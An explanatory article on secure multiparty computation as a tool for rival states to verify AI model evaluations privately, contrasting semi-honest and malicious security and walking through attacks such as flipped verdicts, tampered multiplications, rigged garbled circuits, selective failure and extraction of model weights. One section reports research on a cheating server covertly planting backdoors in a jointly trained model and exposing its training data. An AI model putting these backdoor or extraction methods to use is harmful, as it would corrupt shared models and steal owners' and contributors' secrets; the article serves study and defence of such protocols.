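# Why semi-honest security is not enough for AI verification between distrustful states

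## What are two rival states trying to compute together, and what does "honest but curious" mean?

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs to each other. Cryptographers developed its foundations in the 1970s and 1980s, and organisations have since used it for auctions and for calculations on confidential records. It could also help a state check a rival's claims about its AI systems when neither will reveal its secrets to the other. Many of the fastest MPC protocols are secure only if every party follows the agreed steps. Cryptographers call such a party semi-honest, or "honest but curious".

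### One model, one secret test, one answer

Suppose two states have agreed that neither will deploy an AI model that is too good at helping people make biological weapons. They choose a test of 200 questions and set a limit of 60 correct answers. State A has a new model, and State B has written the test questions and keeps them secret. Both want to learn only whether the model's score is below the limit. A test in which the tester never sees the inside of the model and the model's owner never sees the questions is called a private evaluation. State A, whose model is being tested, is the prover, and State B is the verifier.

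State A's secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The model's answers are also valuable to a competitor, who can use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of distillation in September 2026, and that China rejected the accusation as groundless. State B needs to keep its 200 questions secret because State A's engineers could otherwise train the model to get them wrong while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. Questions about weapons would also reveal what State B's experts know.

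Each side could gain by cheating. State A wants a "yes", and could get one by entering a weaker model than the one it means to deploy, or by changing the score during the computation. It would also like to read the questions before the next test. State B would like the weights, or at least more information about the model than a yes or no, and it might benefit from a false "no" that delays a competitor's release.

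The obvious arrangements all fail on one of these points. If State A hands over the weights, or State B hands over its questions, it reveals its secret to the other. State B could send its questions one at a time to a model on State A's computers, much as the public uses a chatbot, but then State A reads every question and State B cannot tell which model is answering. A third party trusted with both secrets could run the test, announce the answer and keep nothing else, but rivals will struggle to agree on one because each would suspect it of favouring the other.

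MPC replaces this third party with messages between State A and State B. Feng and Yang (2022), in *Concretely efficient secure multi-party computation protocols*, a survey of the field, give the general form: parties with inputs x₁, …, xₙ compute

(y₁, …, yₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ),

and each party learns its own input, its own output and the function f, but nothing else. In the running example x₁ is the set of weights and x₂ is the test set with its answer key. The function f runs the model on the questions, counts the correct answers and compares the count with 60. Both outputs are the same bit.

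### The political situation in late 2026

The example is hypothetical, but the United States and China now have an official dialogue on AI. After their leaders' summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It is unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announced outcome is not a treaty, and it does not let either country examine the other's models.

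In November the US government said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Days after the announcement, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out ways the two countries might turn such goals into claims that each could check. They say that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and they call for more research and testing.

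### Computing on numbers that neither side can read

The simplest tool is additive secret sharing. The parties first choose a number, say 101, and do all their arithmetic on a clock with 101 positions, so that 100 + 3 comes to 2. Suppose one of State A's weights is 20. State A draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 73, and keeps it. It then sends State B the number that brings the total to 20, which is 48 because 73 + 48 = 121 and 121 − 101 = 20. The numbers 73 and 48 are secret shares of 20. State B learns nothing about the weight from its share, because State A drew 73 at random, so State B was equally likely to receive 48 whatever the weight was.

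State B does the same with a number from one of its questions, since a language model first converts text into numbers. If the number is 35, State B can keep 90 and send 46 to State A. The two states can now calculate with 20 and 35, although neither has seen the other's number.

| Value | State A holds | State B holds | Total on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's weight | 73 | 48 | 20 |
| State B's number | 46 | 90 | 35 |
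| Sum of the two | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| Product of the two | 21 | 73 | 94 |

For the sum, each state adds the shares in its own column without exchanging messages with the other. Multiplication takes more work. The product (73 + 48) × (46 + 90) expands into four products. State A can calculate 73 × 46 alone, and State B can calculate 48 × 90 alone, but 73 × 90 and 48 × 46 each require one share from each state.

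The states can use a small sub-protocol, oblivious linear-function evaluation, for these products. State A enters 73 and a fresh random number, say 30. State B enters 90 and receives 73 × 90 + 30, which is 35 on the clock. State A records −30, which is 71 on the clock. There, 35 and 71 add up to 73 × 90, and neither state has seen the other's share. They handle 48 × 46 the same way, except that State B supplies the random number, say 40. Each state then adds up its pieces to get its entry in the last row of the table. The total is correct, since 20 × 35 = 700, which is 94 on the clock.

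A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so the two states can work through it layer by layer on shares. Other operations, such as the final comparison with 60, need further sub-protocols, which also take shares as input and produce shares as output. The states show each other their shares of the one-bit answer only at the end. This method requires a lot of communication. Feng and Yang explain that the parties must interact at every non-linear step, such as a multiplication of two secret values, and that the number of message rounds grows with the depth of the calculation. A large model run on 200 questions involves an enormous number of such steps.

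Garbled circuits, which date from Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, replace the many rounds with a constant number, however deep the circuit is. One party, the garbler, writes the whole function as a circuit of logic gates, replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire with random labels, and encrypts each gate's table so that one label for each incoming wire unlocks exactly one outgoing label. The other party, the evaluator, gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver picks one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. The evaluator works through the circuit gate by gate, seeing only meaningless labels until the last one, which the parties translate into "yes" or "no". However, the garbler has to send a very large file, and each garbled circuit works only once. Secret sharing therefore suits machines on a fast local network, while garbled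 circuits do better over long distances. Two states would have to choose between putting their machines in the same building and moving far more data between their capitals.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

In the table, State A's share of the sum is 18 because State A added 73 and 46, as the protocol prescribes. If it had written down 8 instead, the total would have been 45, and State B could not have noticed the change from its own share, 37. A state whose model scored 64 against a limit of 60 would have a reason to cheat this way, to hide that it had exceeded the limit.

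A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but analyses everything it sees to learn more than it should. A semi-honest State A loads the real model, draws its random numbers properly and sends every message as prescribed. It may also keep a complete record of the exchange and have its best cryptanalysts study it for ten years. A protocol with semi-honest security withstands that analysis. It also protects against an employee who reads the logs or a thief who steals them afterwards.

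A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. It can load a different model, falsify a share, send malformed messages to see how the other side reacts, or quit when it dislikes the answer. The term describes what a party may do, whatever its motive. A hostile government that follows the protocol counts as semi-honest, while a well-meaning government counts as malicious if an intruder has taken over its computers. A proof of semi-honest security does not apply once a party deviates. Some protocols may still be partly secure in that case, but this must be shown separately.

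The number of parties that might cheat also matters. In an honest-majority setting, fewer than half may cheat, while a dishonest-majority setting allows for half or more. Two rival states on their own are always in a dishonest-majority setting, because one cheater is already half of the parties.

They could invite a State C to change this. The owner of a secret would split it into three pieces, so that 20 might become 50, 30 and 41, and give each state a different pair. One state alone lacks a piece and learns nothing, but any two together have all three. The scheme is therefore safe while at most one state cheats, but if State C secretly sides with State A, the two can combine their pieces and read State B's test set.

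According to Feng and Yang, protocols with an honest majority can resist malicious parties without authentication codes, which additive sharing needs for this. They can also ensure that either everyone gets the result or no one does, which is impossible for some functions without an honest majority. Designers of two-party protocols usually settle for security with abort, which lets a cheating party get its own output and leave the other with none. A speed record set by three cooperating servers is therefore weak evidence of what State A and State B could achieve alone.

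### Why so much of the literature assumes good behaviour

Researchers use the semi-honest model partly because it makes security easier to prove. A semi-honest attacker runs the protocol as written and studies the record, so a proof has to deal only with what that record contains. A proof against malicious parties has to hold for every program an attacker might run instead. Semi-honest protocols are also faster, because the parties don't have to prove that they followed the protocol. Designers often start with a semi-honest protocol and add checks against cheating later.

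The assumption also fits many of the places where people want to use MPC. Suppose several hospitals want to study their patients' records jointly but aren't allowed to show them to each other. They have signed a contract and are supervised by a regulator. A hospital that tampered with the calculation would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation, and would spoil a study whose results it wants. The hospitals mostly fear a leak or an inquisitive employee, and semi-honest security deals with both. The assumption similarly fits a company that runs its data through a cloud provider's model, because the provider could lose customers and be ordered by a court to pay damages. The first large practical use of MPC, an auction among Danish sugar-beet farmers in January 2008, took place within one country and under one legal system.

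State B has none of these safeguards. If it suspects that State A entered a weaker model, it cannot get a court order to search State A's data centre. State A, unlike the hospital, may also want the result itself to be false.

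## What exactly does each security model promise?

State B cannot appeal to a court, so it depends on what cryptographers have proved about the protocol. Cryptographers compare the protocol with an imaginary arrangement, the ideal model, in which both states hand their inputs to a completely trusted party that computes f and returns the answers. A protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve against it, the attacker could also achieve in the ideal model. This definition avoids the need to list everything that must not happen, such as State B learning a weight, State A seeing a question, or either state making the other accept an impossible answer. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) calls this a "laundry list" and objects that nobody can tell when it is complete.

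### The semi-honest definition

*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on such proofs, gives the usual definition for two parties. Here x is State A's weights and y is State B's test set. The function f gives f₁(x, y) to State A and f₂(x, y) to State B. In the running example, both outputs are the same yes or no. The protocol is written π.

State A's view of a run is the list (x, r₁; m₁, …, mₜ). It contains State A's input x, the random numbers r₁ it drew, and the messages m₁ to mₜ it received. A semi-honest State A can calculate everything it knows about the run from this list, so it has nothing else to study.

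The protocol π is secure against semi-honest parties if two efficient algorithms S₁ and S₂, called simulators, exist such that for all inputs x and y

(S₁(1ⁿ, x, f₁(x, y)), f(x, y)) ≈ (view₁(x, y, n), output(x, y, n))

(S₂(1ⁿ, y, f₂(x, y)), f(x, y)) ≈ (view₂(x, y, n), output(x, y, n)).

The right-hand side of each line shows one state's view in a real run, together with the answers that both states got. The left-hand side shows a forgery of that view, together with the correct answers. S₁ forges State A's view from State A's input (its weights) and answer, without access to State B's questions. If nobody can tell the forgery from the real view, State A learns nothing about the questions from the real view that it could not have worked out from its own weights and answer.

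The number n is the security parameter, which works roughly like the length of a key, and 1ⁿ is a formal way of telling the simulator how large n is. The sign ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability. It means that every efficient program D that receives either the left-hand or the right-hand side, and outputs 0 or 1, satisfies

|Pr[D(left) = 1] − Pr[D(right) = 1]| ≤ μ(n),

where μ(n) is negligible: as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and one divided by any other polynomial. In practice, according to Evans and colleagues, designers set one parameter to 128 or 256 against attacks that an opponent can work on offline, such as breaking an encryption. They set another to 40 or 80 against attacks that get a single chance during the run, such as guessing a random number that the other side is about to draw. At 40, such a guess succeeds about once in a trillion runs.

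The clock arithmetic from the running example is simple enough to show a whole simulator. Suppose the states only want to add State A's 20 and State B's 35, and both should learn the sum, 55. With the shares from the earlier table, State B draws 90 and receives 48, and State A finally sends 18, its share of the sum. State B's view is therefore (35, 90; 48, 18).

The simulator S₂ gets 35 and 55 but not 20. It draws State B's share at random, say 90 again, and another random number, say 12, as State A's first message. State B's share of the sum is then 90 + 12, which is 1 on the clock, so the simulator writes 54 as State A's last message. The forged view is (35, 90; 12, 54). In real runs, too, the first message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the last one always brings the total to 55. Forged and real views therefore have exactly the same distribution, so no one can tell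 them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

State B can subtract 35 from 55 to find State A's number. The definition permits this because State B could do it however the states computed the answer. The states therefore have to choose a function whose answer reveals little, such as a single yes or no.

The formula pairs each view with both answers because some functions involve chance. In Lindell's example, two parties combine their lists, and each should receive an independent random sample. A faulty protocol gives both the same sample, so each knows what the other received. Each view looks correct on its own, so the fault can be detected only by comparing a view with the other party's answer. For a function without randomness, it is enough to prove that the answers are correct and that each view has a simulator.

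Research on private AI uses this definition directly. *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for a client and a server to run a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on the client's private data. The method takes 54 to 64 percent less time than an earlier system, BOLT. The paper's threat model allows for one semi-honest party, and its security definition requires a simulator for that party's view.

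### What the semi-honest definition leaves out

A semi-honest proof no longer applies once a party deviates from the protocol. The right-hand side of the formula covers only runs in which both states follow π, so if State A changes one message, it no longer describes the run. The protocol might then reveal State B's questions and produce a wrong answer, even though its proof is correct.

Lindell shows how little this promise can mean with protocols that are worthless but still secure in the semi-honest model. One example is a commitment, which fixes a value now and keeps it hidden until its owner reveals it, without letting the owner change it. State B might want State A to commit to its weights before a test, so that State A cannot swap models afterwards. In the semi-honest model, State A can "commit" by saving the weights on its own disk and sending nothing. This is perfectly secure in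 that model, because State B learns nothing about the weights and a semi-honest State A will later reveal exactly the weights it saved. State A can also prove any claim about its AI model by sending the words "this is correct". If the states need a fair coin toss to decide which data centre to inspect, State A can toss the coin alone and report the result.

Computing a joint function of two secret inputs is not trivial even with semi-honest parties, but the security proofs still don't cover a party that deviates from the protocol. In the protocol that Lindell uses to teach semi-honest oblivious transfer, the receiver should learn only one of the sender's two secret bits. A receiver that generates one number differently from the instructions learns both, and the sender cannot detect this.

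### The malicious definition

A simulator for a malicious State A cannot simply start from State A's weights and answer, because State A may not have used those weights at all. It is also not enough to look at State A's view, since State A may be more interested in falsifying State B's answer than in learning anything. The malicious definition therefore compares whole runs in the ideal model with whole runs of the real protocol. If State A is the attacker, a run in the ideal model goes like this:

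1. State B sends its test set y to the trusted party. State A sends its weights x, some other input x′ of the same length, or a signal to abort, which ends the run.
2. The trusted party computes f on the inputs it received and gives State A its answer.
3. State A tells the trusted party to continue or to abort.
4. If State A continues, State B gets its answer. If State A aborts, State B learns only that State A stopped the run.

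In the real model there is no trusted party. State B follows π, and an efficient attack program, Adv, sends whatever messages it likes in State A's place. Adv may also start with background information z, for instance notes from earlier tests. The protocol is secure with abort if for every Adv there is an efficient program Sim, which attacks the ideal model, such that

IDEAL(f, Sim(z), i; x, y, n) ≈ REAL(π, Adv(z), i; x, y, n)

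for all x, y and z. The index i is 1 if State A is the attacker and 2 if State B is, and the condition must hold for both. IDEAL and REAL each stand for a pair of outputs, one from the honest state and one from the attacker, who may output everything it saw.

If Adv could extract one of State B's questions from a real run, Sim would have to produce the same question in the ideal model, which it could not do because it receives only a yes or no there. If Adv could turn State B's "no" into a "yes" by altering a share, State B's output would differ between the two models, because the trusted party does the counting in the ideal model. The definition requires the two outputs to match as a pair, so it covers both secrecy and correctness. It also prevents State A from making its input depend on State B's, so State A cannot tailor the weights it enters to questions it cannot see. Lindell illustrates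 this kind of cheating with a sealed-bid auction in which a bidder bids exactly one dollar more than a rival without reading the rival's bid.

Calling State B's answer correct whenever some set of weights exists that would have produced it is much too weak a standard, because a useless model would produce a "yes" on almost any test. Lindell adds that a suitable input might exist but be infeasible to find, or be easy to find only for someone who already knows the other side's input. The ideal model avoids these problems because State A must hand over a definite input before it receives anything, and the answer must be correct for that input.

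Sim must therefore work out which input Adv is effectively using, a step Evans and colleagues call extraction. Sim runs Adv internally, finds an input that explains the effect of Adv's messages, and sends that input to the trusted party.

They also point to a limit on the right to abort. Whether State B gets an answer may depend on the answer State A received, but not on State B's input. Otherwise State A could rig its messages so that the run crashes only if the test contains a particular question, and it would learn from a crash that the question is there.

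However, the trusted party accepts any weights of the right length, so a maliciously secure protocol does not stop State A from submitting a weaker model than the one it will deploy.

### When malicious security does not include semi-honest security

A protocol that withstands malicious parties does not always withstand semi-honest ones, even though a semi-honest party is a malicious party that follows the rules. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) explains that this happens because of a technicality in the definitions.

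Their example is the logical OR of two bits. Let x be 1 if State A has had a serious AI accident this year and 0 if it has not, and define y the same way for State B. Only State B should learn whether at least one of them has had an accident.

| State A's bit x | State B's bit y | Answer to State B | What State B can infer about State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No accident |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | An accident |
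| 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

Suppose State A sends x to State B in the clear, and State B computes the OR. This protocol meets the malicious definition. If State B is the attacker, Sim sends 0 to the trusted party, whatever State B's real bit is. It gets back x OR 0, which is x, and passes x to Adv as State A's message. Adv then sees exactly what it would see in a real run, and State A has no output that could differ. If State A is the attacker, Sim reads the bit that Adv sends and forwards it to the trusted party, so State B gets the same answer in both models.

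The same protocol fails the semi-honest definition. Suppose y is 1. The simulator must reproduce State A's message from State B's input and answer, which are both 1. These inputs are the same whether x is 0 or 1, so the simulator's output must be the same too. But the real message is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the output can't match both.

The definitions give different results because a malicious State B could learn State A's secret, x, even from the trusted party, by entering 0 instead of its true input, 1. Sending x in the clear therefore gives a malicious State B nothing extra. A semi-honest State B would have entered 1 and learned nothing from the trusted party, but the crude protocol reveals x to it. This could matter if State B behaves honestly and a thief later copies its records, which would contain x.

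*Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* (Wullschleger, 2007) uses the same story for AND and calls it the "asymmetric dating problem". Only the second person learns whether both are interested. If the second person is not interested, the answer is no whether or not the first person is, so the second person should not learn whether the first is interested.

The anomaly depends on who receives the output. If State A also received the OR, Sim could no longer enter 0 for a State B whose bit is 1. Whenever x was 0, State A would get 0 in the ideal model but 1 in a real run in which State B followed the protocol, and comparing the outputs would reveal the switch. Oblivious transfer avoids the anomaly for a similar reason. *On the Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Secure Function Evaluation* (2012) explains that a simulator for a party that behaves honestly can change that party's input only with a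 small probability. Malicious security therefore does imply semi-honest security for oblivious transfer.

Hazay and Lindell fix the mismatch with the augmented semi-honest model, which lets a semi-honest party replace its input before the protocol begins but requires it to follow the protocol exactly with the new input. If State B has had an accident of its own, it may now enter 0, so learning x no longer counts as a breach. Malicious security then again implies semi-honest security in this new sense. The fix changes only the definition, and State A still sends its bit in the clear.

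Wullschleger loosened the definition in a similar way, by letting the simulator change the inputs of a party that follows the protocol. Malicious security always implies this "weak semi-honest" security. However, designers build large protocols out of small ones and rely on theorems that secure parts make a secure whole. These theorems hold for ordinary semi-honest security and for malicious security, but not in general for the weak version, because the simulator for one part may change an input that the surrounding protocol supplied. If two states want protection both from each other and from a thief who copies an honest state's logs, their designers should prove ordinary semi-honest security separately.

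### Honest verifiers in zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. State A could use one to show that the model State B tested is the model State A committed to, without revealing the weights. Such a proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. It must also be sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Finally, it must be zero-knowledge, meaning that a simulator that knows only the statement can forge the verifier's view of the exchange.

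Some proofs, called honest-verifier zero-knowledge, have this last property only if the verifier is semi-honest. Lindell illustrates them with a puzzle about a network of points and lines. The prover claims to have coloured the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. The verifier then picks a line as its challenge, and the prover reveals the committed colours of the two points at its ends. The verifier sees two different colours, made random by the shuffle, and learns nothing about the rest of the colouring.

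If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail the check. In a network of 100 lines, a verifier that picks a line at random therefore has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching a cheating prover in each round. After 4,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping is at most 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 100 quadrillion.

To save time, the prover and verifier can run all 4,000 rounds at once. The prover sends all the envelopes together, and the verifier replies with a list of 4,000 lines. A semi-honest verifier draws this list at random without looking at the envelopes, so the simulator can draw the list before filling them. It then puts two different random colours in the envelopes at the ends of each chosen line and zeros in all the others. Nobody can see into the unopened envelopes, so nobody can tell the forgery from a real run.

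A malicious verifier can instead calculate its list from the envelopes, for example with a scrambling function. The simulator cannot prepare for a list that changes whenever the envelopes do. If the rounds took place one at a time, it could restart the verifier until it guessed the right line, in about 100 attempts per round. With all the rounds at once, it would have to guess all 4,000 lines correctly in the same attempt. Lindell notes that the all-at-once version is not zero-knowledge against malicious verifiers if the simulator may only run the verifier's program and not examine its code. The prover therefore loses the usual guarantee that a verifier cannot read the colours, although this does not prove that a verifier can.

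If State A is the prover, the risk of an honest-verifier proof falls on State A. Soundness protects State B against a false claim, and it has to hold however the prover cheats. Without it, as Lindell remarks, the prover "can just say 'trust me'". State A's secrets are safe only if State B picks its challenges as the protocol prescribes. State A cannot check this by looking at the challenges, because a list that State B has calculated from the envelopes can look just like a random one.

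## What can a state gain by departing from the protocol?

The gap in semi-honest proofs matters only if a state can gain by deviating, and with many protocols it can. By changing a single message, a state can make the other accept a false result, obtain part of the other's secret, or both. The other state often cannot detect the change.

### Reversing the verdict

Suppose the two states have run State A's model on the 200 questions and compared its score with the limit, doing all the computation on shares. The verdict is a bit that is 1 if the score is below the limit and 0 if it is not. Each state holds one bit as its share of the verdict. The verdict is the XOR of the two shares, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

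The model scored 64 against a limit of 60, so the verdict should be 0. State A and State B each hold the share 1. Each sends its share to the other to learn the verdict.

| State A | Share that State A sends | Share that State B holds | Verdict that State B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 1 | 1 | 0 (not below the limit) |
| Flips its share | 0 | 1 | 1 (below the limit) |

State B now accepts a model that failed. It can't detect this from its record of the run, because in an honest run State A's share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the verdict. State A knows that the model failed because it received State B's true share.

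If State B sends its share first, State A can read the verdict before deciding whether to flip its own share. If State A has to send first, it must decide without knowing the verdict, and flipping would turn a pass into a failure if it had misjudged its own model. State B can also flip its share to convince State A that a harmless model failed.

A state can also flip the verdict before the shares are revealed. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that a comparison outputs a single bit, so one error at the last AND gate of the comparison circuit reverses the result. ("Passively secure" means secure against semi-honest parties.) Forcing both states to reveal their shares at the same moment would not help, because the shares would already encode the wrong verdict.

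### One false number in a multiplication

A state that flips the verdict falsifies the result, but one that tampers with a multiplication can also expose a secret. Many secret-sharing protocols multiply with Beaver triples, an alternative to the oblivious linear-function evaluation in the running example. Before the run, the states prepare shares of two random numbers a and b, which neither state knows, and of their product c = ab. On the clock with 101 positions, if a = 20 and b = 30, then c = 95, because 20 × 30 = 600 and 600 − 5 × 101 = 95.

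The states want to multiply x = 7 by y = 5, which they also hold only in shares. Suppose y comes from State B's test set. The states open two differences, which means that each publishes its share and both add the shares up:

d = x − a = 7 − 20 = −13

e = y − b = 5 − 30 = −25

The random numbers a and b act as masks, so d and e reveal nothing about x and y. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product is

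xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.

Each state can calculate its share of this sum alone, because d and e are now public and the states only have to multiply their shares of a and b by them. The total is

95 + (−13)(30) + (−25)(20) + (−13)(−25) = 95 − 390 − 500 + 325 = −470,

which is 35 on the clock, as it should be.

Now State A cheats when the states open d. On the clock, −13 is 88, and the shares might be 91 for State A and 98 for State B. State A adds 10 to its share and publishes 0, since 91 + 10 = 101. State B has no reason to be suspicious, because an honest State A was equally likely to publish any number from 0 to 100. Both states go on with −3 in place of −13:

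95 + (−3)(30) + (−25)(20) + (−3)(−25) = 95 − 90 − 500 + 75 = −420,

which is 85 on the clock. The result is off by 50, or 10 times y. The same calculation in letters shows why:

c + (d + 10)b + ea + (d + 10)e

= (c + db + ea + de) + 10b + 10e

= xy + 10(b + e)

= xy + 10y.

The last step uses e = y − b. State A added 10 without knowing y, and the remaining steps of the multiplication turned that 10 into 10y.

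State A has not learned y yet, because it holds only a share of 85, and that share looks random. The leak occurs when the states open a result that depends on the product. If they opened the product itself, and State A knew from an earlier honest run that it should be 35, State A could subtract 35 from 85 and divide by 10 to get 5. If they open only a yes or no, State A learns whether the extra 10y changed the answer. It can narrow y down by trying other shifts in later runs.

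State A gains nothing from this shift if x is its own input and appears nowhere else in the calculation. Since 17 × 5 = 85, the shift has the same effect as replacing 7 with 17, and State A could have entered 17 in the first place. Even the trusted party of the ideal model would have accepted that input. The attack matters when x is an intermediate value that nobody is supposed to choose, such as the output of an earlier layer, or when x appears in several multiplications and State A changes it in only one of them.

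### Errors on the wires of a circuit

Both tricks are additive attacks. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2015; first presented in 2014) describes a computation as a circuit whose wires carry values from one operation to the next. In an additive attack, the attacker adds a number of its choice to any of the wires, without seeing the values on them. The paper shows that in many simple semi-honest protocols, whatever a cheater does has the same effect as an additive attack. State A added its shift of 10 to the wire that carries x into the multiplication. In a circuit of bits, adding 1 to a wire flips its value, which is how State A flipped the verdict.

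The result covers natural protocols whose secrecy does not depend on a code being too hard for a computer to break. Some of these need an honest majority. Others work without one and build on an ideal form of oblivious transfer or of oblivious linear-function evaluation, so they are closely related to the method in the running example. The result is partly good news for designers, because a circuit that can cope with additive errors can then cope with any cheater. However, *Efficient Multi-Party Computation*, a follow-up, notes that cheaters can do more than add errors in some of the fastest protocols for many parties, and attributes this to packed secret sharing, which makes sharing more efficient. Those protocols need slightly more than half of the parties to be honest, so two states on their own could not use them.

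Jagielski and colleagues tested how much an attacker that has to choose its errors blindly can affect a model in training. In this setting, several servers train the model on data that none of them can read. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and a list of numbers called the gradient determines each adjustment. The servers calculate the gradient with multiplications, so a cheating server can add errors to it. The cheating server doesn't know the current weights, so it trains its own model on other data, works out how a poisoned example would change that model, and adds the same change to the shared one.

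In this way Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors, which make a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger. With simple linear models the backdoors worked almost every time, and average accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percent. Small neural networks needed a different method, which lowered accuracy by at most 4 percent. Someone who checked only the finished model's accuracy could easily miss these backdoors.

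The same kind of tampering also exposed training data. The cheating server made training treat a chosen record as if it had the wrong label, which left a stronger trace of the record in the finished model. In one test on the Texas dataset, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, an attacker could identify 3 percent of the training records without tampering and 76 percent with it. Another attack reconstructed training images almost perfectly, but it reduced the model to random guessing, which its owners would notice. The experiments used small models, and the researchers simulated the errors in ordinary software instead of running a full MPC protocol. Two states training a joint detector for dangerous requests on their secret data would still have to take these attacks seriously, because a cheater could corrupt the detector and learn what the other state contributed.

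### A different circuit with the same shape

The state that garbles a circuit can also cheat by encrypting a different circuit from the one agreed. The evaluator can count the encrypted gates and see how they connect, but in the classic construction it cannot see what each gate does. The semi-honest proof assumes that the garbler encrypted the agreed circuit.

If State A is the garbler, it can pass the test with any model. The table of a gate with two incoming wires has four rows, one for each combination of bits, and State A can put the label for "yes" in all four rows of the last gate's table. State B unlocks one row, as it would in an honest run, and finds the label for "yes".

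State A could also steal one bit of State B's question. It picks a path from the wire carrying that bit to the circuit's output, and rewrites every gate on the path to copy the bit and ignore the gate's other input. State B then reads out the stolen bit as the verdict. If State B were the garbler, it could extract a bit of State A's weights in the same way. Each run gives the cheater one bit, and the honest state gets a verdict unrelated to the test.

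The evaluator has fewer ways to cheat than the garbler. Valid labels are long random strings, so an evaluator that has to return the final label cannot make up the one for the answer it would prefer. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) describes protection against a malicious evaluator as relatively straightforward, but says that protection against a malicious garbler requires techniques with significantly more overhead. Under a semi-honest protocol, each state would therefore have a reason to insist on being the garbler.

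### Learning a secret from a crash

Malicious security rules out crashes that depend on the honest state's input, but a semi-honest protocol may allow them. Suppose State B garbles the circuit and State A evaluates it. For each bit of its weights, State A uses oblivious transfer to pick one of two labels without State B seeing which.

State B now picks one bit of one weight. It offers the correct label for 0 but a meaningless string for 1. If the bit is 0, State A never uses the bad string, and the run ends with the correct verdict. If the bit is 1, State A cannot unlock the next gate and has to stop. State B learns the bit by seeing whether State A stops. Cryptographers call this selective failure. State A may well suspect sabotage, but if it complains, it also reveals that the bit is 1.

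Adding a check for errors may not solve the problem, because the check itself can leak information. In the multiplication with Beaver triples, a shift of 10 caused an error of 10y. On a clock with two positions, a shift of 1 causes an error of y. The check therefore raises an alarm only when y is 1, so whether it raises one reveals y. Genkin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in one of their methods for circuits of bits, which guarantees a correct output or an alarm but allows the alarm to leak information.

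Some descriptions of malicious behaviour overlook that a party can learn something about a secret by making the computation's failure depend on it. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of methods for running language models on private data, gives the example of a party that refuses to send its data, and says that the computation then fails but the data stay private. That is true if the party simply goes silent, but not if it has made the failure depend on a secret.

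### How a client can steal a model

The best-known attack of this kind involves a company and its customers. *MUSE* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) considers a server that owns a neural network and a client that sends it private inputs. The client should learn only the network's prediction, and the server should learn nothing about the input. Many fast protocols for this were secure only if both sides were semi-honest. *MUSE* keeps that assumption for the server but drops it for the clients, since a service has many clients with different motives, and they can easily remain anonymous.

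A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply numbers by weights and add them up, and non-linear layers. A common non-linear step, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This makes the weights hard to steal through ordinary queries, because when a ReLU produces 0, an outsider cannot tell whether its input was −4 or −400. Without non-linear layers, the whole network would be a system of linear equations, which anyone could solve after seeing enough inputs and outputs.

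In the protocols that the researchers attacked, among them Delphi, Gazelle and CrypTFlow2, the client and the server hold additive shares of the numbers between the layers. The client can use its shares to cancel a ReLU:

1. A linear layer produces −4, which neither side can see. An honest ReLU would turn it into 0.
2. The client adds 20 to its share, so the two shares now add up to 16.
3. The ReLU leaves 16 unchanged, because it is positive, and gives both sides fresh shares of 16.
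4. The client subtracts 20 from its new share, and the value is −4 again.

The client only has to choose a shift large enough to make any likely value positive, and it never learns that this one was −4. After doing this for every ReLU, it can solve the remaining linear equations for the weights. The server can't detect the change because the client's altered shares look as random as unaltered ones.

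Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with ordinary model extraction, in which the attacker can only send inputs and study the outputs. The best such method at the time, from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), searched for inputs at which a ReLU switches between zero and a positive number. The new attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries, according to the abstract of Lehmkuhl and colleagues' paper, though their conference slides give 24 as the lower figure. It also recovered the weights exactly, while the older method only approximated them.

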